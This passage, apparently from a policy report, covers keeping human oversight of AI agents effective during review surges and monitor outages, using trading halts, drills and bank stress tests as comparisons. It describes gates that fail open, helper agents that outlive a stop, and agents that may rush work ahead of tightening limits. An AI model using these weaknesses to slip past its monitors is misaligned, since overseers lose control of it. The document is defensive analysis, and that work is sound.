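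The same handover would work much worse in an outage, because people would receive every action instead of a few disputed ones. If a monitor normally cleared nine in ten of the 400 proposals, losing it would increase the two administrators' work from an hour and 40 minutes to more than 16 hours.

Claude Code mostly avoids this by denying actions during an outage, unless the user chooses to switch to manual approval. But when a conversation is too long for Claude Code's own monitoring request, an interactive session may ask the user instead. In an unattended run, the action doesn't happen and the agent continues with other work.

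A company could deny actions by default and let each agent appeal a few denials an hour to a human reviewer. This would keep some human judgement and fix the reviewers' maximum load in advance. However, some sensible actions would never reach a person, and the company would have to decide which agents' appeals came first.

### Limits that tighten as the queue grows

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. When cases exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing and pausing don't require finding more reviewers, which may be hard in the middle of the night. Denying everything as soon as reviewers fall behind would be needlessly severe.

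Reid and colleagues would also let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people handle those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders. They give no figures, since the right ones depend on the team and its work. The table combines their thresholds with Besanson's rule, using waiting times chosen for illustration.

| Expected wait for a reviewer | Low-risk, easily reversed actions | Other reversible actions | Irreversible actions |
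|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | Run after an automated check | Run after an automated check | Wait for a person's approval |
| 10 minutes to an hour | Run, up to an hourly limit | Wait for a person's approval | Stop, unless a named person asks for one |
| Over an hour | Run, up to a lower limit; low-priority agents pause | Wait, and lapse if nobody answers in time | Stop, unless two people agree |
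| No working monitor | Reading and reporting only | Stop | Stop |

Suppose that 300 of the 400 proposals are restarts of services that have a spare copy running, 80 are changes to network settings, and 20 are deletions. Two administrators can together check 24 cases an hour, so the expected wait is far over an hour and the third row applies. The restarts go ahead a few at a time, the deletions stop, and the administrators check the 80 network changes. This takes them three hours and 20 minutes, but they can check the ten most urgent in the first 25 minutes.

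The hourly limit on restarts is essential because restarting one service may be harmless, but restarting all 300 at once could take the whole company offline. Limits on single actions don't prevent this, so the system also has to track how much the agents are changing in total.

The classification also has to depend on the circumstances. Restarting a server erases its memory, which doesn't matter on most nights but could destroy evidence during a break-in. If the company suspects an intruder, the restarts belong in the middle column, and the administrators have 380 cases and nearly 16 hours of work. The scheme saves time only if many actions are safe to run unreviewed, and there may be far fewer of these during an attack.

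The agent proposing an action shouldn't be the one to classify it. A program can do this using simple facts, as in Anthropic's default rules. An agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but the monitor blocks it from deleting stored data or services that are running if it didn't create them, unless the user has named them. It is much easier to establish whether the agent created something than how much its loss would matter.

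A little experimental evidence supports slowing an agent instead of stopping it. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, a design that throttled the agent after it broke a soft limit had 89.5% fewer overruns than one with coded rules alone. Besanson designed both the task and the throttle, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it would help a real company.

### The signal and the override

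The expected wait is a better signal for changing levels than the time cases have already waited, which reacts too slowly. It can be forecast immediately by dividing the number of waiting cases by the number reviewers finish in an hour. A minute after four hundred proposals arrive, none of them has waited longer than a minute, but with reviewers finishing 24 an hour, the forecast is already 400/24, or almost 17 hours.

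Careless reviewing can distort that forecast. If the two administrators start spending 30 seconds on each case, they finish 240 an hour and the expected wait drops to an hour and 40 minutes. If the queue were slightly shorter, the system would relax its limits because people had stopped checking properly. Reid and colleagues recommend also tracking the time spent on each case, how often reviewers overrule the system, and what share of planted errors they catch. If that share falls, the limits should tighten even when the queue is short.

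If the system can't read the queue, it should move to a stricter level. It should also add limits quickly but lift them slowly. For example, it might add limits as soon as the forecast passes ten minutes but lift them only after the forecast has stayed below five minutes for half an hour. Otherwise, lifting the limits would refill the queue and trigger them again.

Relaxing the limits can also be dangerous. When OpenAI disengaged a circuit breaker in March, all the queued changes ran at once. Proposals held during a pause should therefore expire, so that agents have to make new ones based on current conditions.

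Any reviewer should be able to tighten the limits, because a mistaken pause of a few minutes usually does little harm. Reid and colleagues list the powers reviewers need, including stopping an agent, withdrawing its access to tools and undoing actions it has prepared. Stopping an agent must also stop any helpers it has started, or they may carry on without supervision. Reid and colleagues also suggest giving every agent a time limit after which it shuts itself down, in case a stop signal is lost.

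Loosening the limits is riskier than tightening them, and the person who wants it is often responsible for the affected service. A sensible rule would require approval from someone outside that person's team, and the approval would cover a named action and expire soon afterwards. Claude Code has a similarly narrow rule for lifting many of its monitor's blocks. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't lift the block. The user has to name the branch, and the approval normally covers one action.

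However, narrow overrides matter little if people can easily leave the system that enforces them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the automated monitor because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. If limits tighten so often that people look for a way around them, there may be less checking than under a milder scheme.

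### What trading halts have done

Exchanges have long automatically halted trading when prices move too far too fast. They can do this even after market makers have run out of capacity.

During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading in E-mini futures paused for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. The pause was meant to prevent a wave of sales from stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. In the five milliseconds before it began, sales of about 400 contracts from such orders had pushed the price down six points. The pause was a thousand times as long as that drop, which gave computer-driven traders plenty of time to reconsider.

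Selling pressure then eased and buyers returned, according to the regulators' account in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price recovered even though the large sell program kept running until 2:51 p.m. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, although prices might have turned then anyway. The pause didn't prevent the later collapse in individual shares and funds.

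A pause in AI actions would need to be much longer than the trading pause if its purpose were to give people time to think. But the rule that let traders cancel orders during the pause is worth copying. Agents could withdraw proposals that no longer made sense, and the system could merge duplicates, which would shorten the queue while actions were paused.

After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the "limit up-limit down" system approved in May 2012, which prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market. If a share's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

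On 24 August 2015 this system produced 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

Market makers judge what an ETF is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards against a disorderly sell-off kept nearly half of those shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without those prices, market makers had little idea what the funds were worth. ETF prices fell sharply, which set off the halts. So one safeguard helped trigger another. The delayed openings weren't the only cause, since InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking Nasdaq-listed shares, which don't open on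 the New York exchange, was also extremely volatile.

Pausing one AI agent could cause others that rely on it to fail. If a company pauses the agent that updates its stock records but leaves the purchasing agent running, the purchasing agent may keep ordering goods that have already arrived. Agents that share information should pause together, or at least treat information from a paused agent as out of date.

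China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect in January 2016, was the shortest-lived. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon and reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it passed both thresholds within about half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute pause. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

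### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

Critics of the Chinese rule argued that it had caused some of the selling it was meant to stop. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to sell shares by the end of the day to repay investors. With the index down 4%, the manager can wait for a better price, but a further fall could close the market and make selling impossible. The manager therefore sells at once, as do others in the same position, and their sales push the index towards the threshold. Potential buyers have a reason to wait, because they could be stuck with what they buy. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a halt can increase volatility when traders bring their orders forward.

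The magnet effect is hard to confirm from a crash, because an index that has fallen 4% on bad news may well be on its way to 5% anyway. China allows a rough comparison between days with and without a breaker. On both days when the breaker operated, the index went from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening. After regulators removed it, the index fell by about 5% on 11 January and 6% on 26 January without reaching 7%. This fits the magnet effect, but four days can't establish it, and the news was different each time. The market also kept falling that month without the breaker, so the rule wasn't the main reason investors wanted to sell.

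American trading halts provide evidence on both sides. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, but the index fell to the next limit, 550 points, in less than half an hour, and the market closed for the day. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading on four days, and the index never reached the next threshold of 13%.

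The gap between thresholds may explain part of the difference. It was two percentage points in China, while in New York it was less than three in 1997 and six in 2020. A trader who sees the second limit close by has more reason to hurry, and even ordinary volatility is more likely to move the price across a small gap. The 2020 halts are weak evidence about what happens before a first threshold, because on three of the four days the index reached it within six minutes of the opening.

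In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, a 2019 study of individual Nasdaq shares, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and help prices reflect new information, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards. A pause is therefore more useful for correcting a mistaken price than for calming traders.

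People who run AI agents might rush in the same way. An engineer who expects deletions to stop in ten minutes may tell an agent to finish them now. Agents that plan with the current rules in mind, as Besanson recommends, could rush without being told, reordering their work when they detect an approaching limit.

The graded scheme gives people less reason to hurry than a trading halt does, because irreversible actions need a person's approval even at the most relaxed level. Submitting such an action early gains nothing if stricter limits also apply to cases already waiting. Actions in the middle column are more vulnerable to rushing, since they run without a person's approval until the level changes. An hourly limit at every level would help, as would tightening restrictions in several small steps.

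### When stopping does harm

The strictest levels of the scheme are based on the assumption that stopping an agent does no harm. That may be false in a hospital, where an agent might send test results to doctors, assign beds and suggest medication changes. If it stopped entirely, a patient's urgent result could go unread.

Doctors and managers can decide beforehand what should happen to each kind of action when nobody answers in time. An urgent test result could go to the doctor on duty without review, because an unnecessary message is a much smaller mistake than a missing one. A suggested dose change could wait while the system pages a clinician and the patient stays on the current dose. Bed assignments could return to a paper list. This approach replaces Besanson's default of denial with whichever default risks the less serious mistake, and it works only if the staff still know how to use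 the paper list.

Cyber defence is harder because waiting can help the attacker. Suppose an agent wants to disconnect a server because there is a 90% chance that it is sending stolen files to an intruder. A review would take 20 minutes and each minute of theft costs $2,000, so waiting has an expected cost of $36,000 (0.9 × 20 × $2,000). If disconnecting a healthy server costs $50,000, acting at once has an expected cost of $5,000 (0.1 × $50,000). But if the server runs patient monitors and a mistake would cost $1 million, the expected cost of acting at once is $100,000, and the agent should wait.

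If an attacker knew that the defending agent stopped whenever reviews were slow, they could start by flooding the reviewers with false alarms. The organisation can reduce this risk by authorising some defensive actions in advance. For example, the agent might be allowed to disconnect up to 20 office computers without approval, but not to touch anything on a list of critical systems. It would have to reconnect each computer after an hour unless a person decided otherwise. An attacker could still use false alarms to get office computers disconnected, but the damage would be limited and temporary.

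Such limits matter because defensive software can do great harm by acting quickly on every machine. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone procedures. No AI agent was responsible, but the case shows why a defensive agent should act on a few machines before it acts on thousands, even in an emergency.

Some systems have no acceptable fallback. If an agent controls equipment that nobody on duty can operate by hand, stopping the agent and letting it run unchecked may both be dangerous. Graded limits can't solve that problem. The organisation has to keep the agent out of that role until it has either paid for reviewers and monitors that will be available in a crisis or trained people to take over.

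## Testing safeguards that are needed only in a crisis

If a response firm has promised the same ten teams to 40 clients, the clients may not find out until many of them call in the same week. If the chance of such a week is one in ten each year, the firm has a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9⁵). Its record would then look the same as that of a firm with enough teams for everyone.

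A customer that wants to know whether a safeguard will work before a real crisis has to imitate one. It can plant dangerous cases in a busy review queue, switch off a monitor without warning, or arrange for all of a provider's clients to call at the same time.

### Planting dangerous cases at crisis volume

Reid and colleagues recommend inserting synthetic failures, outputs known to be bad, or replays of near misses among the actions awaiting approval. Testers already know the right answer for a case they made up. For a case from the company's own history, someone first has to establish the right answer by reviewing it with enough time and resources. The company then compares the right answers with what reviewers decide under their real workload.

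Suppose a company mixes 40 dangerous proposals with 360 harmless ones and sends them to five reviewers at 80 an hour. Together the reviewers can handle 60 an hour, and nothing they approve in the test runs. After five hours they have reviewed 300 proposals. They have caught 24 of the dangerous ones, approved six and never reached the other ten, so the catch rate is 60%. Leaving out the ten unreviewed proposals would raise it to 80% and hide the effect of the overload.

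Now suppose reviewers with plenty of time catch 36 of a similar set of 40. Load then accounts for about 12 of the 16 failures, and extra reviewers or fewer escalations might prevent those. A larger team would probably miss the other four too, so preventing them requires better training or clearer information. One session gives only a rough estimate, since 24 catches out of 40 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 45% to 75%.

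The company should decide what counts as failure before the test. One reasonable threshold is the catch rate below which blocking every action would cost less than relying on the reviewers. The company also has to count how many harmless proposals the reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 40 dangerous ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Otherwise, the test may measure only how often they agree with the machine.

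A dangerous action can also continue long after it is caught. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that measured only the time until the review began would have recorded 18 minutes and missed most of the delay.

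Other industries use planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the American agency that runs airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratory. AI companies have begun to test their monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people inside the companies who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's test of 1,053 people covered users approving an agent's commands, not staff reviewing a monitor's flags.

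At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags could therefore take years to clear. At 50 a week, it would take 100 weeks. This assumes that people must review all 5,000 flags, whereas the filters normally pass on only about one in 2,000. It also assumes that reviewers work no faster in an emergency, which Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. A test at crisis volume would show how many flags the filters remove when most of them are genuine.

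Planted cases probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. They also cover only the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant. Replayed cases also fail to count errors that the unhurried reviewers missed.

### Removing a monitor or provider without warning

Engineers have long tested computer systems by breaking parts of them on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, traces the practice to a set of tools at Netflix that injected failures into the company's live systems.

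*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how to test an approval gate, the step at which an action waits for permission. The tester names the action, the gate and the person who decides, then disables the things the gate depends on, one at a time. The failures to test include missing programs, unavailable services, timeouts and out-of-date approvals. Each time, the tester tries to get a rejected action through by every available route. The first tests should take place in a contained environment, because a gate that fails in the live system may let a real action through.

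Two of Jarmak's own gates failed open. In an approval queue, missing components let scripts skip the step where they should have waited for a person. Another gate was supposed to keep an agent from changing code until the agent had reproduced the fault, but the gate stopped enforcing this when one required program was absent.

A removal drill should include a known dangerous action before, during and after the outage, because switching a monitor off doesn't show whether it was working beforehand. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, reports 67 checks that had silently run on empty text for months. The drill should also include partial failures, such as a reviewer that returns an empty or garbled answer, sometimes while reporting success. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) tests AI reviewers that fail in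 these ways and treats their answers as failed reviews. Software that instead reads an empty answer as "no problems found" fails open, letting unreviewed work through even though nobody chose that behavior.

Once the gate has passed its own test, the company can test the people and the backup. eWeek suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to check that employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed set of controls for companies' AI agents, calls for quarterly drills with timing records, partly to expose safeguards that exist only on paper.

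The company should measure how long the switch to the backup takes, how much of the normal traffic the backup handles and how many actions run unchecked in the meantime. Any unchecked action that should have waited is a failure, even if it turned out harmless. A backup that works for the first few requests and then rejects the rest is also a failure.

Staff who know the date of a drill can make sure the right people are awake and their passwords work, so at least some drills should come without warning. Surprise drills are riskier, but the company can limit the danger by starting with agents whose actions are easy to undo and by having one person who knows about the drill ready to end it.

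Even a surprise drill is easier to handle than a real outage. When one company stops using provider A for an hour, A's other customers stay with A, so provider B has capacity for it. In a real outage, many of those customers would switch to B at the same time. A short drill also can't show whether tired staff and a limited quota would last three and a half hours, as they would have needed to during Grok's outage in September 2026.

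### Calling one provider from every client at once

If each of the 40 clients tested the response firm on a different day, all 40 tests would succeed, but if 20 called on the same day, ten would get no team. Only an exercise that includes many clients can reveal this shortage.

An organiser independent of the firm would obtain a list of every client with a standby contract and what the firm has promised each one. The organiser would choose a shock, such as a flaw in software that most of the clients use, and estimate how many responder-hours each client would need. During the test, the affected clients would all call within the same hour, and the firm would have to assign named people to each, with a start time and the access rights they need. The organiser could ask a few of these people to log in and begin work, but the firm wouldn't have to send them all.

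Naming reserves is important because firms borrow from one another. In October 2026, Palo Alto Networks found its subcontractors fully booked. If two firms count the same subcontractor as their reserve, each may pass the exercise when tested alone. Testing several firms on the same day would expose the double counting.

The organiser would measure the share of clients who got help within the promised time, the hours supplied as a share of the hours promised, and how long the firm could sustain that level of help. A promised team that doesn't arrive counts as a failure. A client whose contract offers only best efforts has no promise to test, but should at least learn its place in the queue.

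The same exercise is harder for a company that sells access to AI models. If every customer sent as many requests as they would in a crisis, the test could cause the outage it is meant to study. The provider could instead send 5% of the demand expected in a crisis to 5% of its servers. That would test the models' capacity but not the components that all servers share, such as the system for authorising requests, which caused ChatGPT's outage in April 2026.

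The nearest legal precedent is the pooled test in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. If testing a technology supplier for one firm could harm the supplier's other customers, several firms can test it together, led by one of them. The test simulates a cyberattack to find security weaknesses, but it doesn't check whether the supplier could help all those firms at once.

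A common-shock exercise takes place in an ordinary week, so the responders are rested and the firm's own systems work. It also tests only the shock that the organiser imagined. Because 40 clients have to know about it, the firm will probably hear of the date and could cancel holidays or hire temporary staff. The organiser can partly prevent this by agreeing on a period of several months and choosing a day within it at random.

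### How little a few successful drills prove

Suppose a safeguard has passed 20 drills out of 20. If it fails a share $f$ of the time and the drills are independent, the chance of that perfect record is $(1-f)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

The true failure rate may be far lower, but a safeguard that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 drills.

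| Drills, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate | Time needed at one drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 75 years |

A company learns much more from a single failure, because it identifies something to fix. But the fix changes the safeguard, so the earlier passes are weaker evidence about the new version. A new monitoring model or a change of staff has the same effect, so few companies will ever have 59 comparable drills.

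The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble the emergency. Twenty tests on quiet weekday mornings are weak evidence of how the team would cope on a night when half of it is ill. Planting 40 cases in one session doesn't solve this. It gives 40 observations of the reviewers' accuracy, but because the cases all test the same people on the same day, they are closer to one observation of how the team copes with a crisis. Similarly, the 27 market-wide falls in Paris amounted to only two observations of market-wide stress.

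A company can still learn a lot from varied drills, but it can also check capacity directly by comparing the number of people a provider has reserved with the number a shock would require. If 20 clients would each need a team and the provider has reserved ten teams, the shortfall is clear without a drill. Bank regulators rely heavily on this kind of calculation.

### Bank stress tests and the buffers banks didn't use

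A bank run is also a rare event that a calm record does little to predict. Under international rules phased in from 2015, large banks have to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a hypothetical 30-day crisis. The requirement, called the liquidity coverage ratio, is

$$\frac{\text{liquid assets}}{\text{net cash outflow over 30 days of stress}} \ge 100\%.$$

Regulators specify how much money a bank must assume would leave in a crisis. Typical assumptions are 5% of stable, insured household deposits and 40% of the ordinary deposits of non-financial companies. A bank with $60 billion of these household deposits and $40 billion of these company deposits must plan to lose $3 billion and $16 billion, or $19 billion in total. If it can count on $4 billion coming in, it needs $15 billion of liquid assets. A record of always paying its depositors doesn't count toward this requirement.

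Supervisors also test how long a bank would last. In 2019, the European Central Bank asked 103 banks to calculate when they would run out of cash if they lost deposits and access to funding. Under its "adverse" shock, about half reported that they could survive for more than six months.

A review team can calculate a similar survival time. If five reviewers can handle 60 cases an hour and a surge brings 90, the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After 20 minutes, ten cases are waiting, and a new case will wait ten minutes for review. If actions become hard to undo after ten minutes, the team can survive that surge for about 20 minutes, so help that takes an hour to arrive will be too late.

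Such calculations are reliable only if the scenario is realistic. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next. The 30-day rule didn't apply to the bank, but if it had, it would have assumed a much slower run. A scenario for AI oversight based on how fast people cause incidents could also assume too slow a pace.

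Banks also have to be willing to use the liquid assets they hold. The Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, explicitly allows the liquidity ratio to fall below 100% in a crisis, because the assets are meant to be spent. In March 2020, American regulators publicly encouraged banks to use their liquidity buffers and capital buffers, which absorb losses. Most banks kept their ratios above the required levels. In a 2021 review, the Committee reported signs that some banks had been reluctant to let their ratios fall.

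Banks that left their buffers unused that spring weren't necessarily reluctant to use them. Central banks supplied enormous amounts of cash and many banks gained deposits, so they may not have needed their reserves. Comparing banks gives better evidence of reluctance. Jose Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2021 that banks which entered the pandemic close to their capital buffers cut lending commitments to small and medium-sized firms by about 1.4% more per quarter than banks with plenty of room. They seem to have lent less partly to avoid using the buffer. This finding concerns capital, and there is weaker evidence that banks were reluctant to use their liquidity buffers.

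Banks had understandable reasons to hesitate. Using the capital buffer automatically restricts dividends, investors may take a falling ratio as a sign of trouble, and nobody knew how soon regulators would want the buffers rebuilt. A manager with five reserve reviewers might also hesitate if calling them in looked like an admission of failure or left nobody for the following night. A company can reduce this hesitation by deciding in advance what triggers the reserve and how soon managers must restore it. A drill should test whether the manager on duty calls in the reserve.

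### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

The article doesn't specify how many cases each person may handle or how quickly cases may arrive. The closest it comes to a staffing rule is requiring two people to separately confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. That increases the work per case without limiting the number of cases. A regulator could still argue that a person with three seconds for each decision isn't overseeing the system effectively, particularly since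 oversight measures must suit the system's risks and context. But the article includes no explicit duty to test oversight under load.

The duty also doesn't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU has postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For systems built into products such as toys and lifts, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Many companies' internal agents won't count as high-risk.

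DORA, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, goes considerably further. Firms' technology must handle peak volumes and cope with "stressed market conditions or other adverse situations". Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and all but the smallest must practise switching to backup systems. When a supplier's service supports a critical function, the firm needs a "sufficiently tested" exit plan, and the contract must set precise performance targets and require the supplier to test its own contingency plans. Firms must also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier or on several closely connected ones.

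A more detailed European Union technical standard requires firms to use "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms must consider a supplier's failure or insolvency and the loss of a critical number of staff. When they switch to a backup, they must check that important functions can run on it for long enough and that they can return to normal afterwards.

These rules would probably cover an AI monitor that a bank relies on for a critical function, so they come close to requiring that the monitor work under load. But they don't set a standard for the quality of human review. A bank whose agent kept processing payments throughout a drill might satisfy them even if its reviewers had approved everything without reading it.

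American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It doesn't require them to show that oversight works during a surge, but a developer that voluntarily promised in its framework to test this and didn't could face a penalty.

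New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of these main duties requires developers to test oversight under load. An auditor could check whether a developer had kept a promise to run such tests, but incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

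Pistillo and colleagues propose that American developers also report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, and the time from an agent's action to a person's fix. They suggest that the government could treat a sharp rise in that time as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. For this to work, developers would have to report the figure promptly and separately for busy periods, because an annual average would mostly reflect quiet weeks.
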